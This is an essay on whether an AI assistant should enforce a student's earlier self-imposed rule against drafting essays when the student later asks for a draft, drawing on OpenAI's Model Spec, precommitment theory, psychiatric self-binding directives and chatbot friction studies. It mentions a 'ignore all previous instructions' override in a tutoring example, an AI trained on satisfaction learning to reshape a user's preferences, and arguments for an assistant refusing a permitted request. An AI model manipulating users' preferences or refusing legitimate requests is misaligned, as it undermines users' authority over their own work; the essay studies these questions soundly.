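Even an assistant that understood the situation perfectly would need some authority to overrule the student. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't wrong to want chocolate, which is pleasant, but the parent is responsible for the child's diet. The student is an adult, and an assistant is closer to a tool or an employee than to a parent. An executive who tells a secretary on Monday to hold all calls, and on Thursday asks to speak to a client, expects the secretary to connect the call. The secretary might mention Monday's instruction, but would overstep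 by refusing.

The consequences of error support the same conclusion. If the assistant wrongly refuses, the student may fail the essay, and a user who had asked to write their own business emails might lose a client or even a job. If it wrongly complies, the student misses one evening of practice. Neither the assistant nor the company that designed it suffers the consequences of a failed essay, which is a reason for both to be cautious about imposing them on the student.

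This comparison has weaknesses. If a course bans AI drafts, writing one puts the grade at risk too. The comparison also covers only one evening, and thirty evenings like it could leave the student without the skill the course was supposed to teach.

Some employees are also hired partly to push back on what they are told. A personal trainer who let clients stop at the first complaint, for example, would be bad at the job. The argument from role is a good reason for assistants not to appoint themselves as guardians, but it is weaker when a student says they gave the assistant a small part of a guardian's job on Sunday.

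### OpenAI's rule on conflicting instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes a procedure for conflicts like this one. It ranks instructions by their source. The October 2025 version puts OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then its system messages, instructions from developers who build products on its models, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarizes the order within a level as explicit instructions before implicit ones, then later ones before earlier ones.

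Sunday's instruction and Thursday's request are both explicit and both come from the user, so the later one prevails. The 2025 version had no exception for an instruction meant to hold despite later ones. The words "even if I ask you not to" are part of Sunday's message, so Thursday's request overrides them too.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, publishing a reorganized version on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the chain of command as updated, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged." The later message therefore probably still takes precedence, regardless of what the user said in the earlier one about overriding it.

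The new version does add guidance on how models should use memories and past conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes, models should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Under this guidance, Sunday's instruction counts as a lasting preference because the student made clear that it should apply in the future. Thursday's request is for a single draft, so the assistant has no reason to forget the rule afterward and could bring it up again before the next essay.

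OpenAI has also written about requests that people might regret, such as sending an angry email. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says models may point out overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but should not treat their prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. That is sensible advice when an assistant only suspects that the student would rather write alone, but here the student decided and told the assistant so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. An example in which a user has given two sincere and opposite instructions would have been more useful.

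Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant would probably remind the student of the limit and then write the draft, or ask a quick question if it had real doubts. In 2025, OpenAI compared the model to a "conscientious employee" who may object when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. Under these rules, where a limit comes from matters more than how firmly the student words it.

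| Where the limit comes from | Likely result on Thursday |
|---|---|
| The student's message earlier in the same conversation | The later request wins. |
| A saved memory of a message from another conversation | The request wins, but the memory can prompt a reminder or a question. |
| Remarks over the term about wanting to write better | The request wins, because the student never set a limit. |
| A developer's instruction in a tutoring app | The limit holds, and the assistant offers hints. |

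The tutoring case is based on one of OpenAI's examples from 2025. A developer tells an AI math tutor to give a ninth grader hints without solving the problem. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the tutor is supposed to keep giving hints. A company can therefore set a limit that a user's later messages cannot remove, but an adult who types the same limit into a chat can still remove it. Students who can program could partly get around this by building a small app and writing the rule as its developer.

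OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants models to follow a chain of command. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on moral questions at a very broad level. This is a good reason for a model not to enforce OpenAI's ideas about study habits, but a weaker reason for it not to enforce the student's own ideas.

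Another part of the 2025 version suggests a compromise. When a user and a model agree on limits for a task, such as a budget for booking a trip, the model has to keep to them until the user explicitly changes them, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI wrote this for models that spend money and send messages. But if an assistant treated Sunday's rule the same way, the student could not lift it just by asking for a draft, and would have to say something like "drop the rule for tonight." The student would then have to notice that they were breaking their own rule, but could still get the essay in on time.

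### Ignoring Sunday is not neutral

The main difficulty for this view is that Sunday's message was also a request from an adult. The student knew their own habits, volunteered the instruction and correctly predicted what they would ask for. All the arguments for respecting their judgment on Thursday apply to some extent to Sunday's decision too. An assistant that writes the draft is therefore choosing one of the student's decisions over the other.

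Always following the latest message also means overriding a user's earlier plan whenever the two conflict, because people make plans before they are tempted to abandon them. Users who rarely waver won't notice this, but those who most wanted help will find that nothing they say in advance makes a difference. Companies that profit from heavy use have an interest in such a rule, although OpenAI has committed not to optimize for time on its site that doesn't benefit users.

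Defenders of the present request can admit that they are favoring one of the student's instructions over the other. They might argue that one has to give way, and that the student can explain on Thursday what has changed, while nobody can go back to Sunday and ask whether the rule was meant to cover a night like this. That is a real advantage, but the student who will sit the exam in a few months might object, and nobody can ask them either.

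If the assistant is going to comply on Thursday, it should at least be honest about this on Sunday. If it promises to refuse and then gives in at the first request, it has misled the student, who might otherwise have made different arrangements. It could instead say that it will remind the student of the rule but will write the draft if they insist.

The best reply for this view is that the student has other ways to limit their own access to drafting help. They could install a website blocker, use a tutoring app that doesn't write drafts, or have a roommate change the password until the essay is in. Setting up a block takes some effort, so it is better evidence of a serious wish than a sentence typed into a chat. It also means the assistant doesn't have to judge which of the student's wishes is the real one. And if the assistant did refuse, a determined student could switch to a different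 assistant.

The ease of switching to another assistant weakens the earlier argument about the harm a refusal can do. A student who can switch is unlikely to fail the essay because one assistant refused to help. The refusal may not do much good either, but defenders of the present request cannot claim both that refusals are easy to get around and that they are likely to ruin someone's grade.

Outside blocks are also crude. The student wanted to stop asking for first drafts, but may still want comments on a paragraph or help with a difficult article. A website blocker would cut off all of this, and a tutoring app would follow its developer's idea of how much help is too much. The assistant can at least tell a request for a draft from a request for comments, so it could enforce a rule much closer to the one the student made.

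## The view that an assistant should enforce limits set in advance

A student who writes "even if I ask you not to" expects to ask, and is telling the assistant how to respond. People who think the assistant should refuse on Thursday see Sunday's message as a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes a later choice harder or impossible. Their view assumes that people can often foresee their own temptations and may reasonably ask for help against them, but it doesn't require the student to always be wiser on Sundays.

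### Why people ask others to refuse them

The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. If he begs for release, they must tie him tighter. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to analyze what he called precommitment, or self-binding. Verbeek (2007) explains that, on Elster's definition, people commit themselves when they do something now that leaves them with fewer options later than they would otherwise have had.

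Elster thought Ulysses needed the ropes because people prefer whatever they would choose. Once the song makes Ulysses prefer the Sirens to going home, he cannot choose home. The student's case is less extreme. A critic could reply that the student needs more resolve, since plenty of people write essays they would rather not write. But a student who has relied on resolve for several Thursdays and failed has a reason to try something else.

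In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) collected more ordinary cases, such as smokers who carry no cigarettes of their own. He thought such people behave like two people, one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. The first may be in control most of the time, but the second needs control only occasionally to spoil the plan. The student is at a similar disadvantage, because a single message at any point in the evening breaks the rule.

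Not every change of preference is a conflict of this kind. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling describes booking a hotel room when he knows he will want to watch the late movie. If he is content to watch it, he makes sure the room has a television. If he would rather not, he asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. A student who plans to write alone in October and use AI in a busy December is not in conflict with their later self, unlike the student who wrote Sunday's message.

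In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling (1984) lists ways to win such quarrels. People can order lunch in advance, let someone else hold their car keys, or agree to pay $100 to a politician they despise each time they smoke a cigarette without giving a day's notice. Sunday's message is most like handing over the keys, though the student wants to keep using the assistant for everything else.

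### Present bias in the draft example

Economists often describe these reversals with the quasi-hyperbolic model, which David Laibson popularized in the 1990s. In this model, a person values a plan at

U = u(now) + β × (sum of later utilities)

Here u(now) is the benefit or burden the person feels today, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the person has no present bias. If it is lower, the person discounts everything in the future by the same fraction, whether it comes tomorrow or next year. This simple version has no other discounting.

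Suppose that writing the draft alone costs the student 6 in effort on Thursday and brings 8 in benefits later, such as an easier exam. Delegating it to the assistant counts as 0, and β is 0.6. The value of writing alone is then:

On Sunday: 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2

On Thursday: −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2

On Sunday the effort and the benefits are both in the future, so the student discounts both and plans to write the essay. On Thursday the effort counts in full but the benefits are still worth only 4.8, so the student asks for the draft. The essay hasn't become harder in between, and the student hasn't learned anything new.

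An immediate penalty of more than 1.2 for delegating restores the plan, because writing alone is then less unpleasant. A later penalty would have to exceed 2, because the student discounts it too. A refusal is an immediate penalty, but only as large as the trouble of getting a draft elsewhere. If the trouble of opening another assistant is 0.3, the student will open it. A student who responds to a refusal by going to bed gets neither the practice nor an essay.

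Whether people set limits depends on how well they predict their own behavior. A naive person has present bias but doesn't expect it to change later choices, so a naive student would plan on Sunday to write alone, see no need for a rule, and be surprised every Thursday. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind. A sophisticated student knows that Sunday's plan will fail without a limit and is worth 1.2 with one that works, so they would accept up to 1.2 of trouble on Sunday to set one up. A user who says "even if I ask you not to" seems at least somewhat sophisticated.

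Many people are probably somewhere in between. A student who thinks their β is 0.7 expects writing alone to be worth −0.4 on Thursday, and may think a hurdle of 0.5 is enough. The true figure is −1.2, so the hurdle is too small. This gives people a reason to choose firmer limits than they think they need, but it doesn't entitle an assistant to make a limit firmer than the user chose.

The model also doesn't settle the main moral question, which is whether the student should go by Sunday's valuation. Anyone who calls β a bias assumes that the student should, and Rizzo and Whitman asked paternalists to justify that assumption.

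### Why should Sunday's decision bind the student on Thursday?

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the same captain has given them two opposite orders. The danger of death is reason enough for the crew to follow the earlier order. A student working on a first draft faces no such danger, so an assistant needs a different reason to enforce the limit the student set earlier.

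One possible answer is that the student will be grateful later. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold down Captain Ahab while a blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what is happening and why, and begs them not to do it. Schelling first considered this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterward. He later doubted that his thanks would prove anything, since it is easy to favor the hot iron when you are not about to be burned. He noticed the same problem in his views on getting up in the morning. He wrote only when he was awake, so the self that might prefer to stay in bed "goes unrepresented."

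The student's later approval is open to the same doubt. By Friday the effort is in the past, and in the model the student sees only the benefits of having written alone. The student will favor writing alone that Thursday on every day of the term except the Thursday itself, the only day the student has to do the work. Schelling concluded that both selves may be authentic. Anyone the two selves ask for help then has to treat them fairly, much like two people with opposite needs.

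Derek Parfit described a more troubling case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

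People who receive a promise can normally release the other person from it. The wife may feel that her husband can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man he used to be, who is no longer there. Parfit thought this view was defensible, because he held that the psychological ties between earlier and later parts of a life can weaken. But it hardly applies to the student, who has changed very little in four days. It also raises a problem in the Russian's case. If the older man is in effect someone else, it is unclear what right the young man had to give away his land, and if he is the same person, he seems free to change his mind.

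Defenders of enforcement have a better argument if they treat the student as one person who can set limits on their own later decisions. Schelling points out that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, as borrowers do when they promise to repay a loan. The law enforces promises to other people but not vows to oneself. In the United States, he noted, a weight-loss resort could not hold guests who asked to leave, even if they had agreed in advance to be held.

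A limit doesn't have to go that far. Someone with savings in a 30-day notice account can always withdraw the money, but has to wait 30 days for it. Similarly, the student could agree on Sunday that the rule will end one day after they ask to end it. If they asked on Thursday, the rule would still apply until Friday. This seems the most persuasive basis for enforcement, because the assistant doesn't have to decide which wish is the student's real one. It wouldn't give the young Russian what he wanted, a promise he could never cancel.

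Schelling also reports a test that Elster proposed for finding the authentic self. Typically one side of a divided person plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Elster suggested siding with the planner, which would favor Sunday's instruction. But people with anorexia may also plan carefully to defeat their own hunger, and few of their friends would want to help.

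A similar problem arises in training AI systems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. If developers train the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, and she may end up content with habits that would once have horrified her. Training it on her initial preferences avoids that incentive but may lock those preferences in, even if she would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was impractically cautious. These risks are reasons to protect Sunday's instruction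 from the assistant's own influence, but only for a limited time.

### Self-binding in psychiatry

Some people with bipolar disorder face a much more serious form of this problem, because during a manic episode they refuse treatment that they want when they are well. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, they ask clinicians in advance to treat them despite such a refusal, in a hospital if necessary.

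In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report that 77% of 932 people with the disorder thought such directives were a good idea, while 10% did not. Of the 565 whose reasons the researchers analyzed, 82% were in favor, and most of those explained that illness distorted their thinking. Some opponents said that their wishes in a crisis were still valid. One enjoyed mania and felt that it moved their life forward in ways that a hospital stay would prevent.

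Support may be lower among patients in general, because only about 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. According to *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. The link with experience fits the idea of sophistication, since people who have been through a crisis can better predict what they will refuse. The link with trust suggests that AI users may be willing to bind themselves only through a company they trust.

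There is less evidence about directives in use. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, but few people complete one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had directives, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. Some thought a directive could even make compulsory care less likely, by reminding patients what they had wanted when well. The patients had all chosen to have a directive and volunteered to talk about it, so the study probably missed people who regretted theirs.

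In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) followed a patient they call Jessica through a crisis. While manic, she disowned her directive and said she had written it when depressed. There was some truth in this, because the team had postponed a drafting meeting when her mood was low. But the document contained a later note, in her own words, that she was thinking clearly again, and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity to decide. At least 13 professionals dealt with her in the crisis, and only two used the directive. Almost a year after her detention, Jessica still wanted clinicians to follow what she had written when well.

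A single case can't show how often people regret such directives, and Schelling's doubts about gratitude apply to Jessica too. But her case shows the value of recording the circumstances in which someone set a limit. If the student claims on Thursday to have written Sunday's message in a panic, a note of their reasons would help the assistant respond.

Psychiatrists and ethicists disagree about whether these directives increase autonomy. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and found that 38 gave greater autonomy as a reason for directives, while 26 gave reduced autonomy as a reason against. The reviewers suggest that "autonomy" has two meanings here, since a directive can help people live by their long-term plans while stopping them from doing what they want at the time. They recommend "capacity-sensitive" directives,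 which overrule a refusal only when the patient has lost the mental capacity to make the decision. They also recommend clear information about the risks, help with drafting, and an independent review when clinicians use the directive.

The capacity test would rule out enforcement against the student, who is tired at 11 p.m. but still able to make decisions. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes contracts that clinicians would enforce while the patient is probably still competent, which is closer to the student's situation. Defenders of enforcement therefore can't justify it just by pointing to psychiatric directives. They can reply that an assistant only withholds its own help and doesn't detain or medicate anyone. Because this involves so little coercion, a competent person's earlier consent may be enough to justify it if the limit is well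 designed.

### Conditions for enforcing a limit

Schelling's worries about binding vows, together with the psychiatric safeguards, suggest five conditions. An assistant should enforce a limit only if the user set it, it is specific, it expires, it has an emergency exit, and the user can loosen it, but only after a delay.

Sunday's message meets the condition that the user set the limit. Schelling worried most that once people can bind themselves, employers, courts and schools may demand that they do. A university that made its students switch on a no-drafts rule might have good reasons, but the assistant could not justify refusing to write a draft by citing the student's own choice. The same would be true of a limit the company turned on by default.

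The message is only partly specific. Schelling recommends bright lines and clear definitions, and "first drafts" is clear enough for an essay, but it is less clear whether the rule applies to cover letters or whether a detailed outline counts as a draft. An assistant that enforced its own guess about such cases would be setting part of the limit itself, so it should refuse only what the rule plainly covers. It could still be more precise than most blocking software, which often shuts people out of things they still need (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, *SwitchTube*, 2023). The dyslexic user's instruction to stop helping with their writing is clear but far too broad, because it covers every email they send.

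Sunday's message has no end date. Read literally, it would still apply years later in a job where nobody cares who writes the first draft. People in the bipolar survey worried about directives going out of date, and Jessica revised parts of hers after her crisis. If the rule lasted until the end of term, the student could then see whether their writing had improved and decide whether to renew it. An end date would also limit the damage from a harsh rule set in a bad mood.

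The student also left no emergency exit. Schelling's advice on this point is hard to reconcile. In 1984 he told people to "permit no exceptions" to their own rules, but in 1982 he had warned that binding commitments would run into unforeseen emergencies. He added that an exit must not be so easy to abuse that it undoes the commitment. A student whose parent has just gone into the hospital should be able to lift the rule at once, but the assistant cannot check the story. It could allow one immediate exit per term without asking for proof, and a student who used it without an emergency would not have it for a real one later that term.

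The model shows why a rule the student can lift at a penalty can be better than one they can't lift. Suppose that on a terrible night the effort of writing would be 12. Writing alone would then be a mistake even by the standards the student had on Sunday, since the benefits are only 8, but an assistant that flatly refused to help would still hold them to it. If the student could instead lift the rule by accepting an immediate penalty of 3.2, they would write alone whenever the effort was below 8, which is exactly when they would have wanted to on Sunday.

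The figures match because, with an effort of 8, writing alone is worth −8 + 4.8 = −3.2 on Thursday. No real assistant knows a user's β well enough to set such a penalty, and having the user lose the term's only exit is a crude substitute.

A delay handles changes the student can foresee. Schelling suggests requiring notice before a relapse and letting people withdraw the notice. With a 24-hour delay, a request to drop the rule at 11 p.m. on Thursday would take effect on Friday night, too late for the essay. To get a draft on Thursday, the student would have to give notice on Wednesday, when the effort is still in the future. Writing alone is then worth 1.2, so they would keep the rule. But if a lecturer had just moved another deadline and raised Thursday's effort to 12, writing alone would be worth 0.6 × (8 − 12) = −2.4, and they would give notice. The delay stops present bias from overturning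 the rule but lets the student respond to new facts, and the assistant doesn't have to tell the two apart.

This works only if the temptation starts after the deadline for giving notice. A student who already dreads the essay on Wednesday would need a longer delay, which would be harder on someone who has sincerely changed their mind. The dyslexic user's case suggests that strict limits should also start after a delay. If their rule had taken effect a day later, they could have withdrawn it once the colleague's laughter hurt less.

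The student could meet all five conditions with a slightly longer message on Sunday. The message might rule out first drafts of essays for one course until the end of term, allow comments and short outlines, include one emergency exit, and require a day's notice for any other change. The assistant could ask about anything missing. If the student agreed to those terms, the assistant would have a good case for declining on Thursday. The case is much weaker with only the original sentence, because it has no end date and no way out, so the assistant should let the student cancel the rule that night.

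Asking for all this also has drawbacks. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), which discusses the Dutch law on self-binding, argues that too many detailed rules threaten the empowerment of patients. A student who only wants to practice writing may not bother to negotiate terms with an assistant, and may end up with no limit.

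## The view that an assistant should slow use down without forbidding it

People who hold this view want the assistant to give a student a moment to think before it helps, and then do as the student asks. The student can still have the draft, but getting it takes slightly more effort than typing one line. They suspect that many requests for help are habits rather than decisions, and that a small obstacle can be enough to make someone decide. Even a student who won't agree on rules with an assistant in advance might welcome such a pause when the work is due.

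Slowing use down combines parts of each of the other views. It gives some effect to the wish the student expressed on Sunday, leaves the final say with the student on Thursday, and needs no rules about exits or end dates. But it sets aside the words "even if I ask you not to," since the student can still get the draft by asking again.

### Small obstacles before an action

In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould, Cecchinato and colleagues (2016) argue that designers, who usually try to remove whatever slows people down, should put a little of it back. They use "design friction" for points of difficulty in using a technology, and "microboundary" for a small obstacle placed just before an action. They compare a microboundary to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but may decide against the purchase while the ice melts.

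Their explanation draws on psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower, deliberate thinking. A microboundary prompts a switch from the first to the second. For example, dieters who photograph their food before eating get a moment to consider whether they want it. Some office workers who kept answering work email on Saturday nights set up a separate app for it, so that checking personal messages no longer drew them into work. In both examples, people set the obstacle for themselves, and it doesn't stop them from eating the food or answering the email.

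The size of the obstacle matters. When software briefly locks people out of a task, they often use the pause to plan their next step and make fewer mistakes, but if the lock lasts too long, they switch to something else. Cox and colleagues left open whether people stop noticing microboundaries they meet often, and whether microboundaries work better when people control them. Both questions matter for an assistant that someone uses several times a day.

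### Better off by whose judgment?

Slowing people down is a way of steering them, so its defenders need to explain what makes one direction better than another. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein offered a standard in *Nudge* (2008), a book about presenting choices in ways that influence people without removing options. They wrote that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves." By this standard, the assistant needs the student's own opinion that drafting is good for them to justify a pause, and the opinion of teachers isn't enough.

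Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects that the phrase has two meanings. In one of Thaler and Sunstein's stories, Thaler takes away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests are eating too fast, and they thank him. The guests already wanted to stop, so the judgment was theirs. Sugden contrasts them with Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks it sensible. An expert may believe that Bill would eat differently if he had all the facts and reasoned perfectly, but that is still the expert's judgment. Sugden accepts the standard in cases like the cashews but thinks they are much rarer than cases like Bill's.

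The student is like the dinner guests, having described the temptation on Sunday and asked for help with it. A student who has never mentioned drafts is more like Bill. An assistant would need some other justification for making every student attempt a paragraph first.

In a reply, *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) accepts that nudges are mildly paternalistic. He argues that the "as judged by themselves" standard limits the paternalism, and that he and Thaler never meant it to show that nudges aren't paternalistic. A GPS device, for example, is designed to pick a better route than the driver would, but the driver chooses the destination. Sunstein also disputes that few people acknowledge a self-control problem. Of about 200 people he surveyed online, 70% agreed that they had one. That makes the group large, but admitting to a self-control problem is not the same as asking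 someone else to make it harder to give in.

Sunstein concedes that the standard gives no single answer when the nudge itself shapes what people want. He imagines Mary, whose employer could automatically enroll her in either a cheap health plan or an expensive one. She would like whichever plan she got and not want to switch. The student may likewise be pleased on Friday with whichever outcome the assistant steered them toward. This is another reason, besides Schelling's, not to rely on their gratitude. Sunday's message is more useful because the student wrote it before the assistant had done anything to influence the outcome.

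### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) is the most detailed study of friction in chatbots so far. Chen and Gero began with 24 papers from the previous five years and found 73 designs that deliberately made technology less smooth to use. Most relied on one of three mechanisms. Some had users contribute more, for instance by stating a purpose each time they unlocked a phone. Some restricted access to something normally available immediately. Others changed what the system presented, for example by cutting a finished program into scrambled pieces that a learner had to put in order.

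Many designs for phones and social media are meant to make people stop. Chen and Gero instead wanted better involvement and said that their goal was "not to discourage chatbot use as an end in itself." Their results are therefore more relevant to the student's wish to practice than to a wish to spend less time with AI. They rejected early ideas that merely got in the way, such as shaking the text or replacing some nouns with symbols. They also rejected long waits, which seemed punitive in a short exchange.

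They built six interfaces, two for each mechanism. Think Multiplier and User Echo require users to contribute. Think Multiplier rejects any prompt shorter than 20 words and gives a reply about half as long as the prompt. User Echo makes people draft a tentative answer, and then the chatbot comments on it and adds ideas.

Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout restrict access to the assistant's reply. Hold Reveal blurs the reply except while the user holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands and makes copying impractical. Timer Lockout covers the reply and prevents copying and pasting. Users slide a control to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time.

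Less is More and Elenchus change the reply itself. Less is More limits the chatbot to one sentence per turn. Elenchus, named after Socrates' method of questioning, replies only with questions.

Each of the 24 participants used all six, as well as ordinary ChatGPT and a blank page with no AI. With each, they wrote 50 to 80 words on a topic such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs, then rated the workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems meant to clear their short-term memory, they wrote down what they could recall of each text. They also tried to pick out a sentence of their own from three decoys.

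The table shows average changes compared with using ordinary ChatGPT, where ownership averaged 2 out of 5 and recall averaged 0.38 out of 1. Workload combines ratings of mental and physical demand, effort, performance and frustration.

| Interface | Workload | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | +5.73 | +1.92 | +0.23 |
| User Echo | +2.13 | +1.04 | +0.07 (not significant) |
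| Hold Reveal | +4.55 | +1.00 | +0.23 |
| Timer Lockout | +5.65 | +1.21 | +0.29 |
| Less is More | +4.56 | +1.38 | +0.21 |
| Elenchus | +5.59 | +2.25 | +0.40 |
| Writing without AI | +3.44 | +2.71 | +0.50 |

All six interfaces made people feel more ownership, and all but User Echo improved recall. They also made the task harder and slower. People took a little over three minutes with ChatGPT, about twice as long with Think Multiplier, and almost as long again with Elenchus.

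The bottom row is a problem for supporters of friction. People who wrote without AI felt the most ownership, remembered the most, and finished faster on average than with any of the six interfaces. Their workload was also lower than with five of the six. Someone who wants to feel ownership of a short paragraph and remember it should probably write it without AI. These topics needed no research, so the results could differ for a long essay that a student can't start alone. The participants also used each interface only once, so they had no time to get used to it or give up on it, and nobody tested whether they wrote any better afterward.

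Participants using User Echo often liked giving their own view first, but the chatbot could then supply fairly complete prose for them to adopt. Chen and Gero suggest that a single contribution at the start may not keep people involved, so an assistant that asks one question and then writes the draft may have the same problem. Only Elenchus and Less is More, which left users to put the text together, clearly helped them recognize their own sentences.

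Participants also found ways around the constraints. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to get past Think Multiplier, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier answers back in. Some participants adapted more productively. With Less is More, one person asked for a thesis statement, then a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. People averaged about six messages with this interface, compared with two in ChatGPT. They used AI more by message count, but they did more of the assembling themselves. Timer Lockout had the opposite effect on one participant, who gave up on the reply and reported, "I just wrote it myself."

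### Help that starts from the user's own thinking

An assistant can also ask for effort by having users write down their own thinking and then responding to it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in a simulated investment task. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell when people pressed a button. ExtendAI asked people to write out their plan and reasons, then inserted comments into their text about risks and gaps they might have missed, mostly without recommending specific funds.

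The 21 participants used both tools. They took about 17 minutes with ExtendAI, nearly half of it spent writing their reasons, and under nine with RecommendAI. With RecommendAI, 86% felt confident in their decisions, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the investments performed. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues see the gap with RecommendAI as a possible sign of overreliance on its recommendations. The sample was small, the prices were invented, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the results are only suggestive.

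Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some found it annoying to type out their reasons, while others thought the effort kept them from investing on a whim. People who were still making up their minds found the comments useful, but those with a finished plan tended to get confirmation of what they already thought. A student with a blank page at 11 p.m. is probably still making up their mind, unless they have already worked out the argument and put off writing it.

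Question-first modes apply a similar idea to learning, and users can switch them on. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It guides people through a problem in steps, with hints and checks on their understanding. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* said the mode ran on written instructions to the model and warned that its behavior could be inconsistent. Claude's Learning Mode also asks guiding questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*.

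OpenAI tested two versions of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a control group, but found no distinguishable difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into study time. The control group used Google and YouTube without AI, so the trial can't show whether students learned more from study mode's questions than they would have from ordinary ChatGPT.

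Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, better isolated the effect of the questions. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. When people in one group made a mistake, an AI tutor asked them smaller questions until they corrected it, and gave the answer if they were still stuck after six replies. Other groups got an explanation or just the right answer. On later problems like the ones they had practiced, the questioned group scored 9 percentage points higher than the groups that got explanations. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and the questioned group had no advantage on other problems. Their session took almost twice as long, but they found it less frustrating.

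Results in schools have been weaker. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and their test scores rose about as much as they would have from practice on the same site without generative AI. In another trial, high school students who could get answers freely from a chatbot learned less. Students given a version limited to hints avoided that loss, but did no better than classmates with a textbook and notes. For someone who will use AI anyway, avoiding the loss may be reason enough to prefer hints.

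The closest test to the student's essay is *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), in which 65 secondary-school students each used one of two chatbots that would not write essay text. One diagnosed weaknesses in the student's argument and asked targeted questions, and the other gave general guidance. The targeted questions led to more discussion of ideas, at 56% of messages compared with 44% for general guidance. About 40% of students in each group improved their essays. Students who moved from discussing an idea to revising the text tended to improve more, though this doesn't show that doing so caused the improvement. Three students barely did the task and mostly went off topic, provoked the chatbot or asked it to write the essay.

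Partial help therefore seems most useful when each question leads the student to write something. An assistant that discusses the essay with the student until midnight may leave them with better ideas but nothing written.

### Four objections and how defenders answer them

Friction annoys people. One of Chen and Gero's participants complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words," and another, who wanted facts to support an existing argument, was frustrated when Elenchus kept asking questions. People may also dislike a method they think teaches them more. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared a questioning chatbot with an explanatory one for college instructors. The instructors more often said the questioning version helped them learn, but some were irritated when they only wanted an answer, and many preferred one version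 but credited the other with helping them learn.

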